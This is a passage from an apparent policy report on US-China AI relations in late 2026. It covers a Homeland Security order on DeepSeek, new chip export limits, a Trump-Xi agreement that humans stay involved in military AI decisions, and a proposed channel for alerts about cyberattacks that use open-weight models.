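Homeland Security made its DeepSeek order public on October 19, between the two summits. Beijing protested but did not cancel the talks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese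 companies rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The DeepSeek order therefore did not stop the talks. This is weaker evidence about the effect of a general ban on Chinese models, which the commentary was about, because the order applies only to federal civilian agencies and does DeepSeek little harm. Nobody can know whether the two governments would have agreed on more without it. Trump also had his own reason for caution, as he said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

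When he returned from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he insisted that the military AI agreement had nothing to do with competition.

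An alert channel would help somewhat against attacks that use open-weight models. If criminals used GLM-5.3 to break into American banks, Washington could tell Beijing what it had seen and ask Z.ai for help understanding the model's methods. Chinese banks could then fix the same flaws before the attackers reached them.
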